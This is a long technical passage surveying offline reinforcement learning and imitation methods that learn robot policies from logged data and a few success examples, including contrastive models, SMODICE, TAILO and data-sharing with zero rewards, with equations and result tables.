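In an experiment on pushing with images, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while ORIL got worse as the number of examples fell. This fits the idea that ORIL has to learn its reward from the examples, whereas LAEO only has to evaluate $f$ on them. But LAEO averaged $f$ in this experiment, so its 200 examples amounted to one averaged goal. The result suggests that one example is enough when success always looks much the same, but it doesn't show that the robot could learn from a single image which details to ignore.

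The second experiment kept the number of examples at 200 and increased the log from 3,966 attempts to 31,271 and then 300,578. LAEO kept improving as the log grew, while ORIL levelled off. The engineer's log of 5,000 attempts is close to the smallest of these, so she might gain more from adding old recordings than from taking more photographs.

In another test, the camera was placed so that the gripper hid the block whenever it reached down to push. LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%. Hatch and colleagues had predicted this advantage because temporal-difference learning depends on the value of the next image, which is ambiguous when the block is out of sight. LAEO can link an image from before the push directly to one from after it.

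Only the experiment with new drawer positions used the true average, that of $e^f$. At any moment the drawer could reach the closed state in only one of the five training positions, so this average was the right choice, but the experiment did not compare it with the other average.

The trained model can also be used for other tasks. Hatch and colleagues took a model trained only on closing the drawer and gave it one example each of six outcomes, including an open drawer and a half-closed one. They searched for the best action at every step instead of training a policy, starting from 10,000 candidates and narrowing them down over ten rounds. The robot had some success on all six tasks, while random actions never succeeded. The engineer could therefore use a new set of photographs without training a new model of the future, provided the log contains the relevant movements.

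These results probably overstate LAEO's advantage over learning a reward. Hatch and colleagues reimplemented both ORIL variants with TD3+BC, while the original used CRR and learned from whole demonstrations. They list only one value, 0.5, for the assumed share of successes, which is far too high for logs where only about 10% of attempts succeed. They also did not run TD3+BC with the true rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the learned rewards and how much from the offline algorithm. Results from Brandfonbrener and colleagues also suggest that logs with nearly 50% success favour one-step methods in general.

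### Joining pieces of different attempts

Suppose one recorded attempt only reached a drawer's handle, and another started at the handle and pulled the drawer open. Temporal-difference learning can combine the two and assign value to reaching for the handle. A model that only counts what happened later in each recording assigns no value to the reach, because no single recording contains both the reach and the open drawer.

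Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, compared contrastive learning with and without temporal-difference updates. In a small grid world, only the version with these updates could combine parts of different paths to reach new goals. It also found a short route that made up 5% of the data, while the version without them did not. They then ran both offline on D4RL's AntMaze tasks:

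| Maze and dataset | Recorded futures | Temporal-difference updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Small, diverse | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Medium, play | 72.6 | 86.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Large, play | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Large, diverse | 54.1 | 55.6 |

The updates helped in the small and medium mazes but made almost no difference in the large ones, even though longer routes should offer more chances to join pieces. This may be because errors also accumulate over more updates. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the kind of model LAEO uses, found that learning from recorded futures was simpler than an earlier temporal-difference method and tended to work slightly better.

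The engineer could add such updates to LAEO. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) gives a version for the same loss:

$$(1-\gamma)\log\sigma(f(s,a,s')) + \log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s_f))) + \gamma\,e^{f(s',a',s_f)}\log\sigma(f(s,a,s_f)).$$

Here $s_f$ is a random logged state, and training treats the factor $e^{f(s',a',s_f)}$ as a fixed number. This is the recursion from RCE, applied to every logged state as a possible goal. If the policy chooses $a'$, the problem of unfamiliar actions returns. If $a'$ is the next action in the log, the update can still join pieces of different trajectories without scoring an unfamiliar action, but it again gives the behaviour policy's values. It would credit reaching for the handle but still rate the fingertip hook higher.

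The method of Zheng and colleagues needs more care because it uses a ranking loss, which trains the model to score each real future above a batch of random states. With the best score $f$, $e^f$ equals the density ratio divided by an unknown factor that may depend on the state and action. That factor could make a bad action look better than a good one. The engineer would remove it by dividing $e^f$ by its average over random logged states before averaging over the photographs.

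Neural networks can sometimes join parts of separate trajectories without temporal-difference updates by treating similar states alike. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this on a grid where an agent moves boxes. In one test, agents trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid then had to move them to the opposite quarter. The temporal-difference method did this almost perfectly with one box but failed completely with four. Methods that used recorded outcomes did much worse than in training, even with one box. In another test, agents trained with some boxes already in place then had to move them all. Contrastive learning without temporal-difference updates did well, and enlarging the network helped more than switching to temporal-difference updates. These agents collected their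 own data, so a larger network may help less with a fixed dataset.

Geometry offers another way to join pieces. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, learn a distance between states that reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. The network's design guarantees that going from $s$ to $g$ is never further than going through any third state $w$:

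$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g).$$

If the handle is near the starting position and the open drawer is near the handle, the open drawer can't be far from the start, even if no attempt covers the whole route. The method starts with contrastive learning from the log and adds a consistency condition between neighbouring steps. Myers and colleagues prove that if the log covers all states and actions, the learned distance converges to the distance under the best policy, not just the behaviour policy. They report better results than earlier contrastive methods on offline tasks that require joining pieces of different attempts. The method takes one goal at a time, so the engineer would have to aim for the nearest photograph or find another way to combine the distances.

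### Successor models that accept a set of examples

A related family of models can use a whole set of examples with very little extra work. The successor measure of a policy describes which states it will visit after a given state and action, as $p_\beta$ does for the behaviour policy. Forward-backward models learn it for many policies at once, each labelled by a list of numbers $z$. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) writes the approximation as

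$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s_f) \approx \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s_f)}{\rho(s_f)},$$

where $M^{\pi_z}$ is the successor measure of policy $\pi_z$ and $\rho$ is a reference distribution, which can be the log. After training without rewards, the user describes a task by computing $z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[B(s)\,r(s)]$, and the model supplies a policy for it at once. If the reward is $c\,p_*(s)/\rho(s)$, this becomes

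$$z = \sum_s \rho(s)\,B(s)\;c\,\frac{p_*(s)}{\rho(s)} = c\;\mathbb{E}_{s^* \sim p_*}\bigl[B(s^*)\bigr].$$

The engineer would only need to run her twenty photographs through $B$ and average the results. The inner product here approximates the ratio itself, so the average gives the correct value when the approximation is good. LAEO's shortcut also averages the examples, but its inner product approximates the logarithm of the ratio.

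*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that a single model can handle every possible reward exactly only if $z$ contains at least as many numbers as there are combinations of states and actions. With fewer, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors. Training is also unstable because the policies and the model depend on each other. The paper's simpler version learns the successor measure of the behaviour policy alone and, like LAEO, takes one step of improvement. It no longer aims to find the best policy, but it performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains.

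Tests of these models have mostly used rewards, single goals or demonstrations. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, found that the models could imitate an expert from a few demonstrations without further training, and that they matched or beat the best offline imitation methods. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) also infers $z$ from demonstrations. Neither result shows how well an average of isolated success examples would work.

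## Matching the examples by reweighting the log

The engineer's remaining option is to imitate the log, giving more weight to the actions that help open the drawer. The hard part is giving enough weight to the early steps of a good attempt, because they look nothing like the photographs.

### Weights from a classifier

Weighted behaviour cloning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[w(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

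With enough data and a flexible network, the learned policy is $\pi(a\mid s) \propto w(s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$. If one action has twice the weight of another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is twice what it was in the log.

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) computes the weights directly from a classifier's output. Its method, DWBC, uses the positive-unlabelled loss to train a classifier $d$ on a few expert transitions and a large log of mixed quality. The classifier receives $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as well as the state and action, because an action to which a partly trained policy gives high probability is more likely to be an expert's. A logged transition then gets the weight $1/(1-d)$, and an expert transition gets $\alpha - \eta/(d(1-d))$, where $\alpha$ is a constant the user chooses.

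DWBC clips $d$ to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights in the log run from 1.1 to 10. If 1% of the log is good and the classifier recognises all of it, that 1% supplies only 8% of the log's total weight. The expert transitions have to make up for this, so $\alpha$ must be large enough to keep their weight positive. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$, any $\alpha$ below 5.6 makes that weight negative, which pushes the policy away from the expert's actions.

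DWBC had the best score on about three quarters of 36 simulated datasets. In one hopping dataset, Xu and colleagues hid nine of ten expert attempts among 1,000 random ones. DWBC scored 87 there, ORIL scored 60, and cloning the one remaining expert attempt scored 24. DWBC also trained in under two hours, while ORIL took almost nine. DWBC's lead was smaller on the twelve datasets that mixed many levels of skill, where it came first on five and ORIL came first on four.

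*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that with the extra input $\log\pi$, the classifier's output may no longer give a density ratio. The paper instead trains an ordinary classifier and weights each transition by the density ratio its output implies. This method did well on both of the paper's main test tasks, while DWBC did well on only one.

### Why the present state is not enough

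DWBC requires the expert's actions, which photographs don't include. If the engineer leaves the actions out, her weights $w(s)$ depend only on the state. Every action in a given state then has the same weight, so the weight cancels in the formula above. With a flexible network, the cloned policy would be the behaviour policy again, however good the classifier.

She could score the next state $s'$ instead. The pull that opens the drawer would then get a high weight, but a good reach for the handle fifty steps earlier would not, because the drawer is still closed in the next state. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem for DWBC. If the expert data come from the ends of attempts and the log contains the beginnings, the classifier does poorly at separating good beginnings from bad ones.

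*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) raises the related objection that weights based on resemblance to an expert nearly ignore good actions in states the expert never visited. It proposes weights based on whether an action improves on the current policy, which again requires some estimate of what happens next.

### Matching state occupancies

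SMODICE, the method that *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* introduced in 2022, finds weights that take the future into account. It looks for a policy whose state occupancy $d^\pi$ is as close as possible to the distribution of the examples:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(d^\pi(s)\,\|\,p_*(s)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one of a family of distances called f-divergences. Each takes a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and averages it over the ratio of two distributions:

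$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\bigl(p(x)/q(x)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence uses $f(x) = x\log x$, and the chi-square divergence uses $f(x) = (x-1)^2$.

Measuring $d^\pi$ directly would require running the policy. SMODICE therefore brings in the log by multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{log}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|p_*) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{log}}(s)}{p_*(s)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(d^\pi(s)\,\|\,p_{\text{log}}(s)\bigr).$$

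It then replaces the last term with the divergence between state-action pairs, $\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d_{\text{log}}(s,a))$. This is larger by the average divergence between the policy's choice of action and the log's, so the result is an upper bound, and minimising it adds a policy constraint. Any f-divergence that is never smaller than KL also gives an upper bound. With the signs turned round, the problem becomes

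$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}[R(s)] - D_f\bigl(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d_{\text{log}}(s,a)\bigr), \qquad R(s) = \log\frac{p_*(s)}{p_{\text{log}}(s)}.$$

The reward is the log density ratio, so it can be computed from an ordinary success classifier as $R = \log\frac{D}{1-D}$, where $D(s)$ is the probability that $s$ is an example. Implementers should use this definition rather than the paper's, because minimising the loss as printed would drive the examples' scores to zero, and the optimum printed below it gives a reward with the wrong sign.

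### From the dual problem to the weights

The search can run over occupancies $d(s,a)$ instead of policies, as long as some policy could produce them. That requires a flow constraint. The share of time spent in a state must equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that arrives from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'),$$

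where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. SMODICE attaches a Lagrange multiplier $V(s)$ to each constraint, a price for breaking it. This leads to the dual problem, which has no constraints and needs only logged data.

The step also needs the Fenchel conjugate of $f$:

$$f_\star(y) = \max_x\,[\,xy - f(x)\,].$$

If every unit of weight on a transition earns $y$, and a weight of $x$ costs $f(x)$, then $f_\star(y)$ is the highest possible profit. Its slope, $f_\star'(y)$, is the weight that earns it. Here $y$ is the familiar temporal-difference error of a logged transition:

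$$\delta_V(s,a) = R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s).$$

The dual problem is

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f_\star(\delta_V(s,a))\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,V(s),$$

and the cloning weights are

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d_{\text{log}}(s,a)} = f_\star'\bigl(\delta_V(s,a)\bigr).$$

$V$ acts as a value function. Training fits the classifier, then $V$, then the policy, in three separate stages. No stage requires the value of an action that isn't in the log.

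For the chi-square version, SMODICE uses $f(x)=\frac12(x-1)^2$. The weight is then the temporal-difference error plus 1, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose every attempt starts with the gripper on the handle, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A pull opens the drawer, which then stays open. A release leaves it closed for good. The logged controllers pulled 20% of the time. The classifier gives the open drawer a score of 0.73 and everything else 0.27, which makes the rewards 1 and −1. Solving the dual problem gives:

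| Logged transition | Share of log | $R(s)$ | $V(s)$ | $\gamma V(s')$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On handle, pull | 0.02 | −1 | −6.4 | −3.96 | 2.44 |
| On handle, release | 0.08 | −1 | −6.4 | −5.76 | 0.64 |
| Drawer open, stays open | 0.18 | 1 | −4.4 | −3.96 | 2.44 |
| Drawer closed, stays closed | 0.72 | −1 | −6.4 | −5.76 | 0.64 |

The pull and the release start in the same state and earn the same reward, but the pull gets almost four times the weight because of what follows it. The cloned policy pulls with probability $0.2\times2.44 = 0.49$. The values here are negative, although the SMODICE paper writes the dual with $V \ge 0$. Flow constraints are equalities, so their Lagrange multipliers can have either sign, and the paper's closed-form solution does not enforce $V \ge 0$.

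Real data contain only one recorded next state for each transition, so $V(s')$ at that state replaces the average of $V$ over possible next states. A lucky outcome can therefore give a poor action a high weight. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is biased but reports that it caused no harm in the experiments.

### How strongly the log holds the policy back

Pulling always works in this example, but the policy pulls only 49% of the time because the divergence term keeps it close to the log, in which most controllers let go. The KL version would pull 60% of the time.

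The gap between the two policies widens when good behaviour is rare. Suppose only 2% of the logged controllers pulled, and the classifier's scores shifted to match the new density ratios. The chi-square policy would then pull 10% of the time and the KL policy 54%. Unlike the chi-square divergence, the KL divergence contains a $\log p_{\text{log}}$ term that nearly cancels the one in the reward, so the extra reward for a rare success is enough to offset the penalty for departing from the log.

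KL can make training unstable because its conjugate contains exponentials. SMODICE used KL for three locomotion tasks and chi-square for everything else. The paper suggests choosing between them by watching the cloning loss early in training. An initial jump is a bad sign because it suggests that the weights have spread over varied, low-quality data that is hard to imitate.

In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) found a gap in the theory of the chi-square version. The full chi-square divergence is an upper bound on KL, but SMODICE uses half of it, which is not an upper bound. For two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.99 and 0.9, KL is 0.071 and half the chi-square is 0.045. Restoring the factor of two clearly helped on a walking task and made little difference on others. They also note that the chi-square loss allows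 negative weights while $V$ is being trained. These weights are removed only after training, which may also hurt performance.

### An expert who teleports to success

So far the examples could have been states from a whole demonstration. To justify using isolated success examples, the SMODICE paper starts from the objective of Eysenbach and colleagues, the probability that the task is done at a random future step. In terms of state occupancy, this is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[p(\text{success}\mid s)]$. With $p_U$ for the user's sampling distribution, as before, the derivation is

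$$\begin{aligned}
\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[p(\text{success}\mid s)] &\ge \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\log p(\text{success}\mid s)]\\
&= -\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_*) + \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_U) + \text{const}\\
&\ge -\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_*) + \text{const}.
\end{aligned}$$

Maximising the last line matches the policy's occupancy to the photographs. An expert with that occupancy would jump to an open drawer in a single step and spend all its time there. The paper calls this a teleporting expert.

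The first inequality is Jensen's, which replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms. That average gives too much weight to a few states where success is very unlikely, so the bound can be higher for a worse policy. Suppose one policy spends 80% of its time in states where success is certain and 20% in states where its probability is 0.01, while another spends all its time in states where the probability is 0.5. The first succeeds with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.50, but their averages of the logarithms are −0.92 and −0.69.

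The second inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. It drops $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,p_U)$, the term that corrects for how often the user visited each state. We then don't need $p_U$, which is unknown, but the policy must now match the proportions of states in the examples. In the four-state log from earlier, 80% of the examples showed the open drawer with the gripper on the handle and 20% showed it with the arm away. A policy that spent all its time in the first state would be at a distance of 0.22 from the examples, and one that spent all its time in the second would be at 1.61, although the drawer is open in both.

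A more basic problem is that no real policy can match a teleporting expert. The robot starts with the drawer closed, and none of the examples show a closed drawer. The KL divergence is infinite if the policy spends any time in a state that the examples lack. Taken literally, the objective cannot rank policies, because the divergence is infinite for all of them.

SMODICE works in practice because a classifier gives closed drawers low but nonzero scores. Each step before success then carries a finite penalty, so a faster route is usually better. In the paper's grid world, the learned policy took a shortest path to the goal, where its occupancy was 0.915. No other state had an occupancy above 0.01.

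However, the size of the penalty depends on how the classifier extrapolates. A score of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, and a score of 0.0001 gives −9.2. The photographs do not determine which of these a given closed drawer should get. Ignoring discounting, a 25-step route through states that score 0.01 has a total reward of −115, while a 20-step route through states that score 0.0001 has a total of −184. The policy could therefore take the longer route for a reason unrelated to the task. Clipping the log-odds at, say, −5 would limit this effect.

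### Results with success examples

The SMODICE paper tested isolated success examples on four simulated tasks:

- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot had to reach the end of a U-shaped maze. The log combined about 350,000 transitions from attempts at the maze with a million random ones.
- In Kettle and Microwave, a robot arm had to move a kettle or open a microwave. People had operated the arm to record about 137,000 transitions in a kitchen, and each recording covered only some of the possible jobs.
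- In the point-mass task, a dot had to move to the left edge of a square. The log contained equally many attempts at each of the four edges.

Each learner received 300 success states. The experiment compared SMODICE with behaviour cloning and with two methods that used TD3+BC to train the policy, ORIL and recursive classification (RCE). SMODICE did best on all four tasks and was the only method to solve Microwave. RCE solved the other three, but less well and with large swings during training. ORIL made no progress on most tasks. Even behaviour cloning could move the kettle, because many of the recordings began with that step.

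In the point-mass task, SMODICE gave much higher weights to transitions on the way to the left edge than to the rest of the log. The weights were highest near the start of the path and fell towards the end, whereas a classifier's score would rise.

These results are good evidence that SMODICE can find the relevant part of a log, but the tests suited it. The success states were measurements instead of images, and they came from the log itself, so SMODICE could not use lighting, camera or background to tell the two sets apart. The engineer's photographs come from a separate session and may differ from the log in all three.

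The comparison with ORIL is weaker evidence about learned rewards in general. Both methods used the same kind of classifier, but ORIL trained its policy with TD3+BC, and CRR or IQL might have done better on these mixed logs. Episodes in Kettle, Microwave and the point-mass task also ended on success, so a positive reward could have taught ORIL to delay finishing.

To test whether the classifier mattered, the researchers ran SMODICE with a reward of zero everywhere. In theory, this leaves only the divergence from the log, so every weight becomes 1 and the method reduces to plain cloning. In practice, the full method gave expert transitions much more weight relative to random ones than the zero-reward version did, and it produced much better policies. But this ablation used whole demonstrations without actions, and nobody repeated it with success examples, which give the classifier far less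 information.

### DemoDICE and poor logs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, developed a closely related method at the same time. It compares state-action pairs instead of states, so it needs demonstrations with actions. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d_E) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d_{\text{log}}),$$

where $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy. Like SMODICE, it solves a convex problem and then clones with weights, which avoids the unstable contest between policy and classifier in adversarial imitation.

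The SMODICE researchers adapted DemoDICE to success examples by giving it a classifier that sees only states. The table shows scores at the end of training:

| Task | SMODICE | DemoDICE with a state classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 47.3 | 32.7 |
| Point mass | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Kettle | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Microwave | 60.3 | 0.1 |

They attribute DemoDICE's unstable training to the exponentials in its KL objective. SMODICE reached 60.3 on Microwave, so calling that task "solved" was an overstatement.

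The term with $\alpha$ causes a different problem by adding a second pull towards the log, which the reward does not cancel. On the datasets that Xu and colleagues built from many levels of skill, DemoDICE scored below 3 on hopping, walking and running. They attribute this to the method keeping the policy close to a poor log. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* makes the same criticism and loosens the constraint, so that the policy can match the log's distribution less closely.

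### Weights from the recorded future

Yan and colleagues found that SMODICE can fail when transitions are missing from the log. In the KL version, the value of a typical state appears in the loss twice, once because the state ends one transition and once because it starts the next. Training lowers the value through the first appearance and raises it through the second, so it settles at a finite value. If a camera fault deletes the second transition, nothing raises the value, and it falls without limit. The last state of an attempt has the same problem unless the training code treats it as lasting forever.

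Their experiments confirmed this. When they deleted 5% to 50% of the transitions from four locomotion logs, SMODICE's values often diverged and its policies collapsed.

Their own method, TAILO, does not learn values at all. It weights each action by the scores of the states that followed it in the same recording:

$$w(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j \exp\bigl(\alpha R(s_{t+j})\bigr).$$

When the recording ends, the formula repeats the last state forever. Suppose an open drawer scores 0.9 and a closed one 0.1. With Yan and colleagues' settings, $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\gamma = 0.998$, an action 50 steps before the drawer opens gets a weight of about 7,050, while an action in an attempt that never opens the drawer gets 32. An early reach for the handle now gets a large weight if the drawer later opens, and a missing frame barely changes the sum.

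TAILO also does more to avoid false negatives. It first trains a classifier with the non-negative loss, uses it to pick the 80% of attempts that look least like the examples, and then trains the final classifier with only those as negatives. But in an ablation, this mattered less than how TAILO turns scores into a policy.

TAILO did slightly better than SMODICE on three of the four tasks with success examples, and both were close to perfect on the fourth, Kettle. Its lead was larger on logs with gaps and on locomotion logs with only 40 expert attempts among a million random steps.

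TAILO's drawback is that it cannot join pieces of different attempts, because each weight depends on a single recording. SMODICE can join them because $V$ carries value between recordings that pass through similar states. The engineer's log contains complete successes, so TAILO would be the easier method to try. If no attempt had completed the task from start to finish, TAILO would have little to copy.

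### When the examples and the log barely overlap

SMODICE, DemoDICE and TAILO all depend on a classifier that compares the examples with the log. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that SMODICE and DemoDICE belong to a family of dual methods that also includes CQL. It also shows that the imitation methods in this family share the weakness of assuming that the log covers every state the expert visits. When the examples and the log barely overlap, or there is little data, a classifier can separate them without learning anything useful about the density ratio, and its errors then spread through the values.

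Their remedy, ReCOIL, mixes the log into both sides of the comparison:

$$D_f\bigl(\beta d^\pi + (1-\beta)d_{\text{log}}\;\|\;\beta d_E + (1-\beta)d_{\text{log}}\bigr).$$

The two mixtures are equal exactly when the policy matches the expert, so the target is unchanged. But the second mixture includes every logged state, and the objective needs no classifier. Under this objective, the distance between a teleporting expert and any policy that stays within the log would also be finite. ReCOIL needs the expert's actions, so it can't learn from the photographs alone.

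In *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024) remove that requirement with a later method, DILO, which uses the fact that the next state reveals much about the missing action. DILO learns a value $V(s,s')$ for moving from one state to the next and weights the logged actions by $e^{\tau V(s,s')}$, where $\tau$ sets how selective the weights are. It uses no classifier and minimises the mixture divergence itself instead of an upper bound. They report better results than earlier methods in simulation and on a real robot, where the earlier methods were more sensitive to the quality of the log.

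DILO still needs consecutive expert states, but each photograph shows only one. The engineer could pair each photograph with itself, as if the expert had teleported to that state and stayed there. No one has tested this. Consecutive images of a moving arm are rarely identical, so the network might learn to assign high value to a still arm instead of an open drawer.

Later work has extended classifier weighting. As a baseline, *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds to DWBC a second classifier, trained on undesirable behaviour, and subtracts its score from the first classifier's. This would suit an engineer who has recorded failures as well as successes. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* uses a classifier's output to decide how often an offline algorithm trains on each combination of state, action and goal. It still uses learned values, and the classifier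 only steers training towards goals the robot can reach.

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, from May 2026, still builds on classifier weights but warns that they become unreliable when the log is far larger than the expert data, because the imbalance biases the classifier's decision boundary. The paper adds a term to the classifier's loss to correct this. The engineer's imbalance is extreme, with twenty photographs against half a million logged images, and equal sampling does not make up for having so few photographs.

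## When the data matter more than the reward

Every method so far is mainly a way to derive scores, values or weights from the examples. Two studies suggest that these sometimes contribute little to the result. On some logs, an offline algorithm learns a good policy even if every reward is zero or every true reward has its sign reversed. Good performance on such a log is therefore weak evidence that the reward used in training was a good one.

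### Zero reward for all unlabelled data

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that has true rewards for a small set of transitions and none for a much larger set. Its method, UDS (unlabelled data sharing), needs no reward model. It gives every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, here 0, and runs CQL on both sets together.

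UDS needs some transitions with rewards, which photographs cannot provide. The engineer would have to watch perhaps 100 of her 5,000 attempts and give a reward of 1 to each image in which the drawer is open. UDS would then treat the other 4,900 attempts as failures, even if a quarter of them succeeded.

Setting the missing rewards to zero can do little harm. Let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of the transitions with state $s$ and action $a$ that have true rewards. The average reward for these transitions is then $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If the 100 attempts are a random sample, $f$ is about 0.02 everywhere, so the average reward is about 0.02 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one. Every return shrinks by the same factor, and the best policy stays the same. CQL's penalty does not shrink, however, so the engineer would have to lower its weight. The argument also assumes that the network averages the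 labels of similar images and does not memorise which images had true rewards.

### A bound with three terms

Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return $J(\pi)$ of the learned policy. Let $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ be the behaviour policy of the combined data. With high probability,

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{mix}}),$$

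where $D$ measures how far the policy's choices differ from the data's, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the policy constraint. The proof assumes that states and actions fit in a table and that the data contain every combination of them.

**Reward bias** is the cost of the wrong labels:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d^{\text{mix}}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr)\,(1-f(s,a))\,r(s,a).$$

The product $(1-f)\,r$ is the part of the reward that the zero labels hide. The bias is the mixture's hidden reward minus the learned policy's. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $f = 0.02$, and the drawer is open 10% of the time under the mixture and 60% under the learned policy, the bias is $100 \times (0.1-0.6) \times 0.98 = -49$. Here the negative bias raises the bound, because the policy is much better than the labels indicate.

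The bias can also be large and positive. Suppose every labelled attempt hooks the handle with a fingertip and every unlabelled attempt grips it firmly, so all the reward for the firm grip is hidden. If the mixture spends 30% of its time holding the drawer open with a firm grip and the learned policy never does, the bias is 30.

**Sampling error** comes from learning about the world from limited data. It is on the order of

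$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(s)}{n(s)}}\,\right],$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the combined data contain state $s$. A hundred times as much data makes this error ten times smaller, provided the policy stays equally close to the data.

**Policy improvement** is the last term in the bound. In this analysis, the algorithm maximises the estimated return minus the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D$. Imitating the mixture would incur no penalty, so the algorithm chooses a different policy only if its estimated return exceeds the mixture's by at least the penalty.

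The bound compares the learned policy with the mixture, not with what CQL would learn from the labelled data alone. Adding many useless attempts makes the mixture worse, so the guarantee can weaken even if the sampling error falls.

### Where zero rewards help and where they hurt

Yu and colleagues expect UDS to work in three situations:

- The labelled transitions are a random sample of all the data. Then $f$ is constant, and the bias is negative for any policy that improves on the mixture.
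- The two sets differ in quality. If the labelled data are excellent and the rest are poor, zero is nearly the right label. If the unlabelled data are excellent, zero is wrong, but adding them improves the mixture that CQL keeps the policy close to.
- The task is long and the unlabelled set is very large. The sampling error grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the reward bias grows only in proportion to it.

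They tested different combinations on the simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | UDS | True rewards for all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Random actions | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Expert | Random actions | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
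| Expert | Half-trained controller | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Half-trained controller | Random actions | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

In the second row, only the random transitions have their true rewards, and every expert transition has the lowest reward. The policy still comes close to expert level, presumably because CQL keeps it close to the data, 99% of which came from an expert. With only 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, UDS scored 10.0, while training with the true rewards scored 71.9.

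UDS failed in the last row. The random data added no good behaviour, and the zero labels hid part of the reward for hopping. In the fourth row, adding the unlabelled data lowered the score even with the true rewards, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop.

UDS also failed when the labelled data were already broad. On a door-opening task with 152,000 labelled transitions, the success rate fell from 14.8% to zero. On three tasks with a simulated walker, the average return fell from 927 to 797, mainly because the robot got worse at jumping.

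### Giving some unlabelled data less weight

To reduce the reward bias, Yu and colleagues keep the zero labels but change how much each unlabelled transition counts. Their analysis favours transitions that the learned policy would make itself and that are also common in the labelled data. Computing the ideal weights would require state occupancies, which are hard to estimate offline, so they use an existing method called conservative data sharing. It weights an unlabelled transition by

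$$w(s,a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{ref}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights change. For single tasks, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the median Q-value of the labelled data. If that median is 0.4 and $\tau = 0.1$, a transition worth 0.6 gets a weight of 0.88, and one worth 0.2 gets 0.12.

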